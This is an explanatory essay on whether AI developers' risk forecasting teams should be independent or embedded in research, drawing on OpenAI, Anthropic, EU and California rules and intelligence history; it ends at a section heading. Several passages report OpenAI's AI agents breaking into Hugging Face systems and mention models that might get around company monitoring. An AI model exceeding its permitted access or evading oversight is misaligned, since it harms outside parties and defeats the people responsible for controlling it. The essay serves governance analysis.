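# Should AI developers' risk forecasting teams be independent or embedded in research?

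## Risk forecasting inside an AI company, and what independent and embedded mean

A risk forecasting team at an AI company estimates how likely the company's upcoming models are to acquire dangerous abilities or cause severe harm, and when that might happen. These teams work at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A typical question is whether the next model will be able to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. Managers need an answer before the model exists, because protections take time to build.

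People who think a frontier developer needs forecasters disagree about where to put them. An embedded team is part of the research organisation and reports to its leaders. An independent unit belongs to the same company, but its reporting line, budget and members' careers do not depend on the leaders whose projects it assesses. Some people would rather rely on embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's. They differ from an embedded team because they work for someone else.

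People disagree about this because forecasters who work beside researchers learn more about the next model but also have more reason to avoid upsetting those researchers. Scholars who study intelligence agencies call the resulting distortion politicization, meaning that pressure or self-censorship shifts an assessment toward what decision-makers want to hear.

### What hangs on a forecast

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which are their rules for assessing and handling severe risks. Most of these rules depend on capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability that oblige the company to act when a model reaches them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human intervention.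 A model also reaches this threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The framework then requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

Suppose a model is in training and managers ask for the probability that it will cross this threshold within 90 days. A high enough probability triggers work immediately. OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding, and it requires extra controls during development for models it forecasts will reach Critical. The managers must also decide whether to disconnect the training environment from the internet, which staff may use the model, how much computing power to set aside for monitoring, and whether to postpone the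 largest training run.

These decisions can delay research and take up computing power, as OpenAI's handling of its model Astra showed in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, which was still unreleased. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on OpenAI's latest models and a hold on its largest planned run of that kind. OpenAI also added monitoring that used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models themselves used. The company said it slowed down because of the evidence about Astra and a separate incident in which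 its AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

None of the three announcements gives a probability, and their evidence comes from tests of a model that already existed. A forecast with 90 days' notice of the 7 August finding would have reached managers in early May, and they might then have secured the research environment before the test results arrived. OpenAI gave this reason for forecasting in the first version of its framework, in 2023, saying that forecasts provide "lead times" on safety and security measures.

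The notice has to start well before release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it, and they expect the most advanced systems to exist inside companies first. A model capable of cyberattacks can do damage at that stage, if it misbehaves as an agent or someone steals it, before the public knows about it.

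### How a forecast differs from an evaluation

An evaluation measures an existing model. Testers give it tasks, record the results and compare them with the threshold. The result is often less firm than it sounds, because better tools or prompting may later draw out abilities that the testers missed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, and the company reports having treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that capability tests show what a model can do but do not measure the risk it poses. Someone still has to estimate who would misuse the ability, what defences they would face and how much damage they would do.

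A forecaster faces all of that uncertainty plus the uncertainty of training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that overall training error falls predictably as developers add data and computing power, but individual abilities can appear abruptly and make extrapolation fail. Signals inside the model sometimes appear before the ability does. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) compared training runs with the same configuration and found a correlation of 0.977 between when an internal precursor formed and when the ability appeared. The median warning was 975 training steps. A rule based on training error correlated equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. These results show that the best evidence may come from measurements that only people with access to the training run can make, though they are still some way from a 90-day forecast of hacking ability.

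Another method uses data from older models to forecast the risk of new ones. Experiments that measure how much a model helps people do harm can take months, and new models arrive much faster than that. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore proposes a regression, an equation fitted to past models that uses a model's public benchmark scores to predict how much it helps people do harm. Forecasters would then apply the equation to the next model. The forecast could be wrong if that model's benchmark scores relate differently to the help it gives.

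The team also has to define the event, which is hard. A 90-day forecast about Astra made on 20 May 2026 would have closed on 18 August, after OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical ability but before it decided that Astra had it. Whether the event happened in that window depends on which of those statements counts, so whoever words the question has some influence over the answer.

Risk forecasting staff do more than estimate probabilities. OpenAI has advertised for a threat modeler to handle "identifying, modeling, and forecasting frontier risks". A threat model is an account of how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm. Another OpenAI job advertisement, *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks*, lists measurement as the Preparedness team's first task, which includes predicting what OpenAI's systems will be able to do.

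### Four features of independence

The word "independent" covers four features, and a company can choose each one separately.

The reporting line determines who manages the head of forecasting. Control of budget and careers is separate, and covers who sets the team's headcount and computing allowance and who can promote or dismiss its members. The right to escalate or publish lets forecasters take a forecast to the board, a regulator or the public even if managers dislike it. Guaranteed access to information lets them see training plans and test results without relying on the goodwill of the people they assess.

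The invented teams below each have some of these features and lack others.

| Team | Reports outside research | Budget and careers safe from research leaders | May escalate or publish | Guaranteed information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters in the research group with a written right to go to the board | No | No | Yes | No, though they overhear a great deal |
| Unit under a chief risk officer that must request data project by project | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
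| Unit under a chief risk officer whose promotions research leaders decide | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside assessors with employees' access, whom research leaders hire and bind to secrecy | Yes | No | No | Yes |

An organisation chart shows only a team's reporting line, not the other things that affect its independence. A unit that must request its data can look independent on paper, yet a research leader can weaken its 90-day forecast by answering slowly. Assessors outside the company may not be independent either. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits that were described as external although the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, is stricter. It requires an "independent external" party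 to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, and to be free from its control in reaching conclusions.

Whoever controls the team's budget can also end the team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

Some of the features also conflict. A company that shares its training plans with forecasters will usually want them to promise secrecy, and a strict promise takes away their right to publish.

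### Calibration and the Brier score

Comparing how well the two arrangements forecast requires a measure. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a team gives 20% to each of fifty events, about ten should occur. Calibration alone is too easy a test, because a forecaster who knows the long-run average can repeat it every time and be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing a dangerous model from a harmless one.

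The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards that ability to distinguish. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the model in training crosses the cyber threshold within 90 days, a team that said 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and a team that said 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the model stays below the threshold, the scores are 0.04 and 0.49. A single result proves little about either team, because an event with a true probability of 20% still happens one time in five. Separating skill from luck requires an average over many forecasts.

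### Bias and variance

Forecasts can go wrong in two ways, and the dispute over where to put the team is largely about which is worse. Bias is the average error in one direction, for example a habit of understating risk. Variance measures how widely forecasts scatter around their own average; it is the square of their spread, or standard deviation. The two add up to the average squared error:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

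Here "error" means how far a forecast is from the probability that a forecaster with all the available evidence, and no pressure, would give. The argument for embedding is that inside knowledge reduces the scatter, while advocates of independence argue that keeping forecasters separate from research leaders reduces the bias.

In a hypothetical example, an embedded team understates risk by 10 percentage points on average, and its forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 points, so its mean squared error is 10² + 10² = 200. An independent team has no bias but has poorer information, so its standard deviation is 15 points and its mean squared error is 0² + 15² = 225. The embedded team is slightly more accurate. If pressure raises its bias to 15 points, its mean squared error rises to 15² + 10² = 325, and it becomes much less accurate than the independent team. The two teams are equally accurate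 when the embedded team's bias is the square root of 225 − 100, or about 11.2 points.

Squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, but in a safety decision one may do more harm than the other. Suppose the company tightens security whenever the forecast is 30% or more, and the true probability is 40%. If errors follow a bell curve, the embedded team, with its downward bias of 10 points, forecasts below 30% half the time, and the independent team does so a quarter of the time. The embedded team therefore misses twice as many warnings, despite its better score. The advantage reverses when the true probability is 20%, because the independent team then raises a false alarm about one time in four and the embedded team about one time in fifty. Which team a company should prefer depends partly on how harmful a missed warning is compared with a false alarm.

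A company also can't determine which team forecasts better by running both for a year and comparing their records. Errors of 200 and 225 squared percentage points are 0.0200 and 0.0225 on the Brier scale, while chance adds 0.24 to even a perfect forecaster's expected score when the true probability is 40%. Telling the two teams apart would take thousands of resolved forecasts, and frontier developers train only a handful of major models a year.

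A forecast must also influence decisions to be useful, however accurate it is. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and top leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. If managers ignore a correct forecast of a 70% risk, training proceeds as it would have after a forecast of 5%. An arrangement that produces slightly less accurate forecasts may therefore prevent more harm if managers take them more seriously.

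### The comparison with intelligence agencies

With so few AI cases to study, people who argue about this question usually turn to United States intelligence, where people have debated it since the 1940s. Its analysts work under several arrangements. The Central Intelligence Agency is outside the departments that make foreign and defence policy, and it keeps its analysts in a separate directorate from the officers who run spies. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research are inside departments whose policies their findings may undercut. On major questions, the agencies agree on a formal judgement called a National Intelligence Estimate, which records any dissents. Like forecasters at an AI company, these analysts work in secret for powerful people who often hope for a particular answer. Official inquiries into their failures have produced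 a long public record.

The comparison is weakest in what each group forecasts. Intelligence analysts mostly assess foreign governments, whereas forecasters at an AI company predict their own employer's behaviour. Whether a model crosses the cyber threshold within 90 days depends on how much hacking practice the company includes in its training and whether it delays the run. Research leaders know those plans, so closeness to them is more valuable than closeness to a Secretary of State, who can only guess at a foreign government's intentions. A forecast can also lead the company to prevent the predicted event. If a team forecasts a 70% chance and the company responds by postponing training so that the event does not happen, the team receives a Brier score of 0.49 even though its forecast was useful.

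The pressure on forecasters also differs. An intelligence analyst in Washington may face a president committed to a war or a treaty, but has no financial stake in the outcome. Staff at an AI company often own shares in it, and a forecast that delays a release can make their colleagues lose revenue and a lead over competitors. Commercial pressure may therefore bias forecasts more than political pressure does, or in a way that is steadier and harder to notice, and the history of intelligence is not enough to determine which.

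Finally, there are few cases to learn from in either intelligence or AI. The best-known intelligence episodes are famous because something went wrong, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often closeness distorts judgement. In AI, Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. A frontier developer can learn from intelligence history how an assessment becomes distorted, but not whether its own embedded forecasters are off by 5 points or by 15.

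## How AI companies arrange risk forecasting in 2026, and what the law asks of them

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the staff who forecast severe risk also do other work, such as testing models, and the chief executive mainly decides what happens to their findings unless the board intervenes. The companies differ more in where they put these staff. In 2026 OpenAI moved them closer to its research leaders, while Anthropic put a team that probes its models' limits into a new institute meant to inform the public.

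### OpenAI's Preparedness team

In a 2023 statement for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI announced a team called Preparedness to do the research and monitoring behind a new safety framework. OpenAI adopted the first version of the framework that December. The framework's stated purposes included tracking, evaluating and forecasting catastrophic risks, and it also set up the Safety Advisory Group. Aleksander Madry led Preparedness until July 2024, when OpenAI reassigned him.

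OpenAI opened and closed three other safety teams over the same period. None focused mainly on forecasting, but their closures show how easily the company's leaders could end a team. The technology news site TNW gives the dates in *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Superalignment, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people, began in 2023 with a pledge of 20% of the company's computing power. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and Fortune later reported that the team never received the computing power. AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the wider world were for AI that matches people at most work, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned.

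OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted from September 2024 to early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Platformer describes the team's purpose as promoting the company's mission, which is quite different from technical research on control, though TNW calls the team Superalignment's successor.

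In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams. According to TNW, which drew on a Wired report, Chief Research Officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese in the new post of VP of Research and Safety. Chen wanted safety staff to influence decisions about models earlier. Johannes Heidecke, whose duties as head of safety systems had included the preparedness evaluations, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. The merger made OpenAI's risk forecasters an embedded team, since the executive above them now also leads research.

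### The dispute over whether Preparedness still exists

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and given its subjects, including biology and cybersecurity, to senior staff in existing teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report. On 18 August, TNW added a reply from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain, the head of safety. TNW acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then.

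In both accounts, senior specialists each take charge of one kind of risk, but the accounts differ on whether those specialists still form a team. OpenAI says they do and points to the manager they share. According to the Financial Times, the team ended when its subjects went to different groups. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself. OpenAI did not name a successor in its reply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it, but OpenAI published that document in May, before the reorganisation.

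It matters for forecasting whether anyone still combines the specialists' estimates, because risks in one subject can change the risks in another. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* warns that a model with High cyber ability that can also act alone for long periods might get around the company's monitoring, and OpenAI would then struggle to track every other risk. A biology specialist who assumes that monitoring will work therefore needs the cyber specialist's forecast. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could combine the estimates, but OpenAI has not said publicly whose job this is.

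### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI staff compile test results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can determine whether a model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper tests. It then reviews the proposed safeguards and makes a recommendation.

Management firmly controls this group. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a designee appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. The same executive decides whether to accept the remaining risk and release a model, and provides the resources to carry out the framework. The framework also lets leadership decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

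The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can review these decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The Foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* after OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026. They addressed it to the board, the committee and a Mission Advisory Council, and described all three as responsible for overseeing safety.

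Forecasts have only a small formal part in this process. OpenAI uses them to decide whether to test a model partway through development, and the Safety Advisory Group can recommend long-term investments that it expects future models to need. The framework requires two reports, one on a model's abilities and one on its safeguards, but it doesn't require anyone to give the group a probability or a date. A specialist who sees a 70% chance of a model crossing the cyber threshold may well tell the group, but the group could complete its required work without that estimate.

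OpenAI has sometimes changed the people in this process without announcing it. In 2025 a spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the Safety Advisory Group for two months. A former employee told the newsletter that even inside OpenAI it was hard to find out what the company had promised on safety and who was working on it.

OpenAI has since added to the process. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported plans for a Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out controls for each stage of a model's life, including one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. These reviews give forecasters fixed dates to work towards.

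### Anthropic's institute and its forecasting work

Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute in March 2026 under Jack Clark, a co-founder who became Head of Public Benefit. The Institute took in the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find the limits of their abilities, and two teams that study AI's effects on society and the economy. Anthropic said the Institute would start new teams and was already working on "forecasting AI progress". It also said the Institute's staff would use information that only AI developers have and report candidly on what they learned.

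Anthropic has not publicly named a leader for the forecasting work or said whether it grew into a team. The Institute's closest later publication, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposes measuring how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. All three measurements describe the present. A forecaster could use them, for example by extrapolating the share of research that AI does, but a forecast of severe harm would also need assumptions about what faster research leads to.

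The link between the Institute and the company's decisions is also unclear. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, requires "internal subject matter experts" to assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months, but does not specify which team they come from. The Frontier Red Team is an obvious candidate for some of the work, but Anthropic could equally give the drafting to people in its research groups.

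### Who signs off risk at Anthropic

After colleagues criticise a draft, it goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then share the report and their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board's members.

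The rule changes if the executives rely heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the argument that its models add relatively little danger because other developers' models pose similar risks anyway. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this as a special case in which the board and the trust must both approve the report. The level of approval therefore depends partly on the risk estimate. Two executives can approve the report if the experts find that the absolute risk is low, but they also need consent from the board and the trust if the risk is high and they want to proceed because competitors will. Underestimating the risk would remove this check on the decision as well as misinform the people making it.

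Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research. Whether a review is required can therefore depend on the company's own forecast. According to Anthropic (2026), the trust has been able to request a review itself since April 2026 and must now approve the choice of reviewers. The power to request a review reduces the company's control over whether one takes place.

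Under the policy, Anthropic also promises to delay development and release as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence shows that no rival will soon match it. The delay would last until the company can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. To know whether the promise applies, someone must forecast the capabilities of both Anthropic's next model and its competitors' models.

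Anthropic has acknowledged that such predictions are difficult. Its earlier policy called for a safety margin, so that tests would give warning before a model trained with up to six times as much effective computing power could cross a threshold. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, because its techniques could not give confident predictions. It relied on "rough predictions" instead and said it might later need quantitative ones. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like.

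Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states its main claims in words. One is that severe, hidden and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". One reader may take that to mean 1% and another 10%, and nobody can calculate a Brier score from it. The report does cover some unreleased models and Anthropic's review of models before internal use, which brings the assessment closer to the point when a forecast is useful.

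At Anthropic, as at OpenAI, the chief executive publicly announces the largest decisions. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Dario Amodei had announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists accountability as an element the companies' policies share, though each company handles it differently. The frameworks Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in 2025 describe who is responsible in much less detail than OpenAI's and Anthropic's do.

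Google DeepMind relies on early-warning tests, each with an alert level low enough to show that a model may reach a dangerous ability before the next round of testing. To set that level, staff have to predict how fast abilities will grow between rounds, so the method includes a forecast but doesn't require a forecasting team. Under the February 2025 version of the framework, when a model reached an alert level, the response plan went to one or more internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council, for approval.

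Meta's 2025 framework starts from catastrophic outcomes and works backwards to the abilities that could produce them. Staff and outside experts hold regular exercises to anticipate new threats. Research or product teams review the remaining risk, and a leadership team decides whether to release the model. xAI planned to make an individual "risk owner" responsible for each main area of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. None of the three frameworks gave forecasters a separate reporting line.

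### The four features at OpenAI and Anthropic

Public documents say enough about two of the five companies for a rough comparison.

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reports outside research | No, since the July 2026 merger | Yes for Institute staff; unknown for the authors of Risk Reports |
| Budget and careers safe from research leaders | No sign of it; the merged organisation manages the staff and the chief executive funds the framework | Unknown; the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees resources |
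| May escalate or publish | Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework; no right to publish | Staff can report breaches through several channels; the Institute publishes, but two executives approve Risk Reports |
| Guaranteed information | Employees can request summaries of test results, with limits | At least 200 employees receive full Risk Reports; no written right to see training plans |

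Anthropic's reporting channels are more detailed. At least one executive who receives reports must not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about that officer can go to a board member. The board also receives quarterly updates. However, these channels are for reporting breaches of the policy. If managers persuade a forecaster to lower an estimate from 70% to 30%, the forecaster may have no breach to report, because neither company has published rules for producing a forecast.

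### What the European code asks for

European rules call for forecasts more directly than either company's own framework does. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Providers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary 2025 code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined.

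That chapter requires companies to define tiers of risk and estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies. They must also explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

OpenAI's case shows how such an estimate could be useful. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for cyber risk, and the top one closely matches the company's Critical threshold. When OpenAI published the framework in May 2026, it had not rated any of its models above High, which corresponds to the middle tier. The code therefore called for an estimate of when a model would reach the top tier. Less than three months later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Astra reaching that tier. The published framework contains no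 such estimate. However, it is a summary of a fuller document, as the code allows, so OpenAI may have given the Commission an estimate that the public cannot see.

The chapter also divides responsibility for risk into four roles: overseeing how the company handles risk, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. A company meets this requirement if, among other things, the executive in charge of support and monitoring does not also run research or product development. OpenAI's VP of Research and Safety would not meet that condition. OpenAI could still comply by giving the role to someone else or by showing that a different arrangement works equally well. Its framework assigns oversight for EU purposes to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited but doesn't identify the executive in charge of support and monitoring.

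The code is looser about the independence of staff. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include giving staff who assess risk the incentives and enough independence to provide an unbiased view, letting people openly challenge decisions, and not retaliating against workers who take concerns to the authorities. Companies must also give the people responsible for managing risk adequate money, staff, computing power and information. These provisions touch on all four features of independence, but each company can decide where its forecasters sit. An embedded team could satisfy the provisions if its members had enough protection.

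### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk and what internal governance practices it uses to make sure staff follow the process. The law lets each company design those practices and doesn't require forecasts of when a model will cross a threshold.

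The law is stronger on internal use. A company must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also review its risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. Regular reporting gives a company a reason to keep someone working on these risks between releases.

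OpenAI applies these rules through its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when models circumvent oversight. This seems narrower than the law, which gives circumvention as one example of internal risk. OpenAI may deal with other internal risks under its older *Preparedness Framework*, which also covers major new agents that only its staff use. OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as the foundation of its approach when it announced the new one.

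SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, a description that fits forecasters well. A company may not punish them for telling the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public, if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The protection does not cover telling a journalist or an outside evaluator, and it does little for forecasters whose managers ignore their forecasts. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

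### What the companies do not disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their thresholds and many test results, but neither has published a record of dated, numerical forecasts of when its models would cross those thresholds. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it estimates the probability of harm from cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, but it doesn't give the figures. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a Brier score for OpenAI's forecasters or check whether their accuracy changed after the July merger.

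The companies also reveal little about the people involved. OpenAI did not name the executive its catastrophic risk specialists report to until it replied to TNW in August 2026. When it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, it did not say who had reached that conclusion. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how many staff forecast severe risk, what their budget is, or who decides their pay and promotion.

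Outside assessors sometimes see evidence that a company won't let them publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that the redactions existed. It added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell whether a different assessor would have drawn the same conclusions.

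## The case for placing forecasters inside research

People who want forecasters inside research argue that a separate team usually learns about a model too late to affect it. By the time the team receives the model, researchers have chosen the training data, used most of the computing power and planned a release. Forecasters who work beside researchers can see early results, learn what the researchers expect from a training run, and object while the project can still change.

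### Mark Chen's reasons

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, gave practical reasons for merging the company's safety and research teams in July 2026. He told staff in a memo that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, Wired). He also told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the later changes to Preparedness in similar terms, promising "deeper integration" between research, safety, security and model development, according to CTech.

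Neither executive mentioned forecasting, but the point about speed applies to it. Suppose a separate team needs six weeks to get access to a model, test it and write up a forecast. That is about a quarter of the release cycle if the company releases a model every six months, but more than two-thirds if it releases one every two months, which leaves managers little time to act. An embedded team can start before the model is finished and revise its forecast as results come in.

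The CIA had a similar problem in the 1960s. Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* recounts a comparison by Ray Cline, who ran the agency's analysis during that decade. Cline said that policymaking under Eisenhower was like football, with a play for the analysts in every huddle, because Eisenhower held regular meetings and read intelligence estimates for them. Under Kennedy it was more like basketball, with the players always moving, and the analysts' work often arrived too late. Chen's account of OpenAI sounds closer to Kennedy's way of working.

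However, Chen's argument treats the faster schedule as fixed, when OpenAI sets it. If releases come too quickly for good forecasts, managers can also slow the releases. Embedding forecasters is more useful if they can challenge the schedule as well as keep up with it.

### Changing a project before it is finished

OpenAI's experience with Astra shows how disruptive it is to add precautions late. After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its monitoring had focused on the work it considered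 riskiest and had not covered every training run that used tools.

A forecaster in the research organisation would have been well placed to notice that gap, because the people who set up the runs know which tools the runs use. A forecaster who expected the model to be good at hacking could also have asked researchers to isolate certain runs first or to leave some hacking exercises out of the training. The company can't change the exercises after training without retraining the model. But OpenAI's researchers already knew which tools the runs used and the gap remained, so being close to the work doesn't guarantee that anyone will point out a problem.

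TNW adds that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. Forecasters who sit with engineers can explain a warning to the people who would have to change the system.

The Hugging Face break-in would probably have forced some response under any arrangement, so supporters of the merger have only a weak case for crediting it with the August slowdown, which came a few weeks later. Comparing OpenAI before and after the merger would also not settle whether it helped, because by TNW's count July was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

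### Kendall's complaint about prediction

The argument for closeness long predates AI companies. In 1949 the historian Sherman Kent published *Strategic Intelligence*, which recommended keeping intelligence analysts separate from policymakers. Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly run Latin American analysis at the CIA and its predecessor, attacked the book in his review, *The Function of Intelligence*.

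Kendall wrote that Kent and the leaders of American intelligence were too preoccupied with prediction. In a passage that Davis quotes, Kendall said they treated the course of events as "a tape all printed up inside a machine", which analysts read out to the planners. Kendall wanted analysts to help leaders influence events instead.

This led Kendall to distinguish absolute predictions from contingent ones. An absolute prediction might be that General de Gaulle will take power in France six months from today. A contingent prediction identifies the factors that will determine whether and when he takes power, and how outsiders could influence them. Leaders can do more with contingent predictions, but Kendall thought analysts rarely made them because they regarded American policy as a domestic matter outside their work. Their reports therefore never considered what might happen if the United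 States chose a different policy.

Few people agreed with Kendall in 1949, and Kent's later writings did not respond to the review. Yet even Kent conceded in his book that distance from policymakers was a greater danger than closeness. Robert Gates revived much of Kendall's view while running the CIA's analysis from 1982 to 1986. He complained that analysts understood how every government worked except their own, and wanted them to explain in every assessment what their findings meant for American policy. Many analysts resisted, and those in a course Davis taught would regularly cite Kent in their defence.

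### Forecasting the company's own choices

Kendall's complaint applies more strongly to an AI company. American policy was one influence among many on who governed France, whereas a frontier developer's own plans largely determine what its next model can do. A forecast that ignores those plans leaves out some of the main causes of what it predicts.

In a hypothetical example, research leaders are considering three plans. For each plan, a forecaster estimates the chance that the model will cross the cyber threshold within 90 days.

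| Plan | Chance that leaders choose it | Chance of crossing the threshold under it |
|---|---|---|
| Full run with extensive hacking practice | 50% | 70% |
| Full run with little hacking practice | 30% | 35% |
| Postpone the run | 20% | 10% |

A forecaster who has to give a single number multiplies across each row and adds the results:

0.5 × 70% + 0.3 × 35% + 0.2 × 10% = 47.5%

That number doesn't help leaders choose a plan. If they have privately settled on the first plan, the number is also 22.5 percentage points too low, which adds about 0.05 to the forecaster's expected Brier score. The three separate estimates are more useful because they show that reducing the hacking practice would halve the risk.

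Contingent forecasts also avoid penalizing a forecaster whose warning leads the company to postpone a run, because the 70% estimate applied only if the run went ahead. The drawback is that the company cannot check the accuracy of its estimates for plans it rejected.

Kendall's argument shows that forecasters need to know the company's options, but they may not have to report to research leaders to learn them. An independent unit with guaranteed access to training plans could fill in the same table. An embedded team, however, also hears about options that nobody writes down, such as a safer version of a run that researchers discussed and dropped.

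### Analysts beside operators at the CIA

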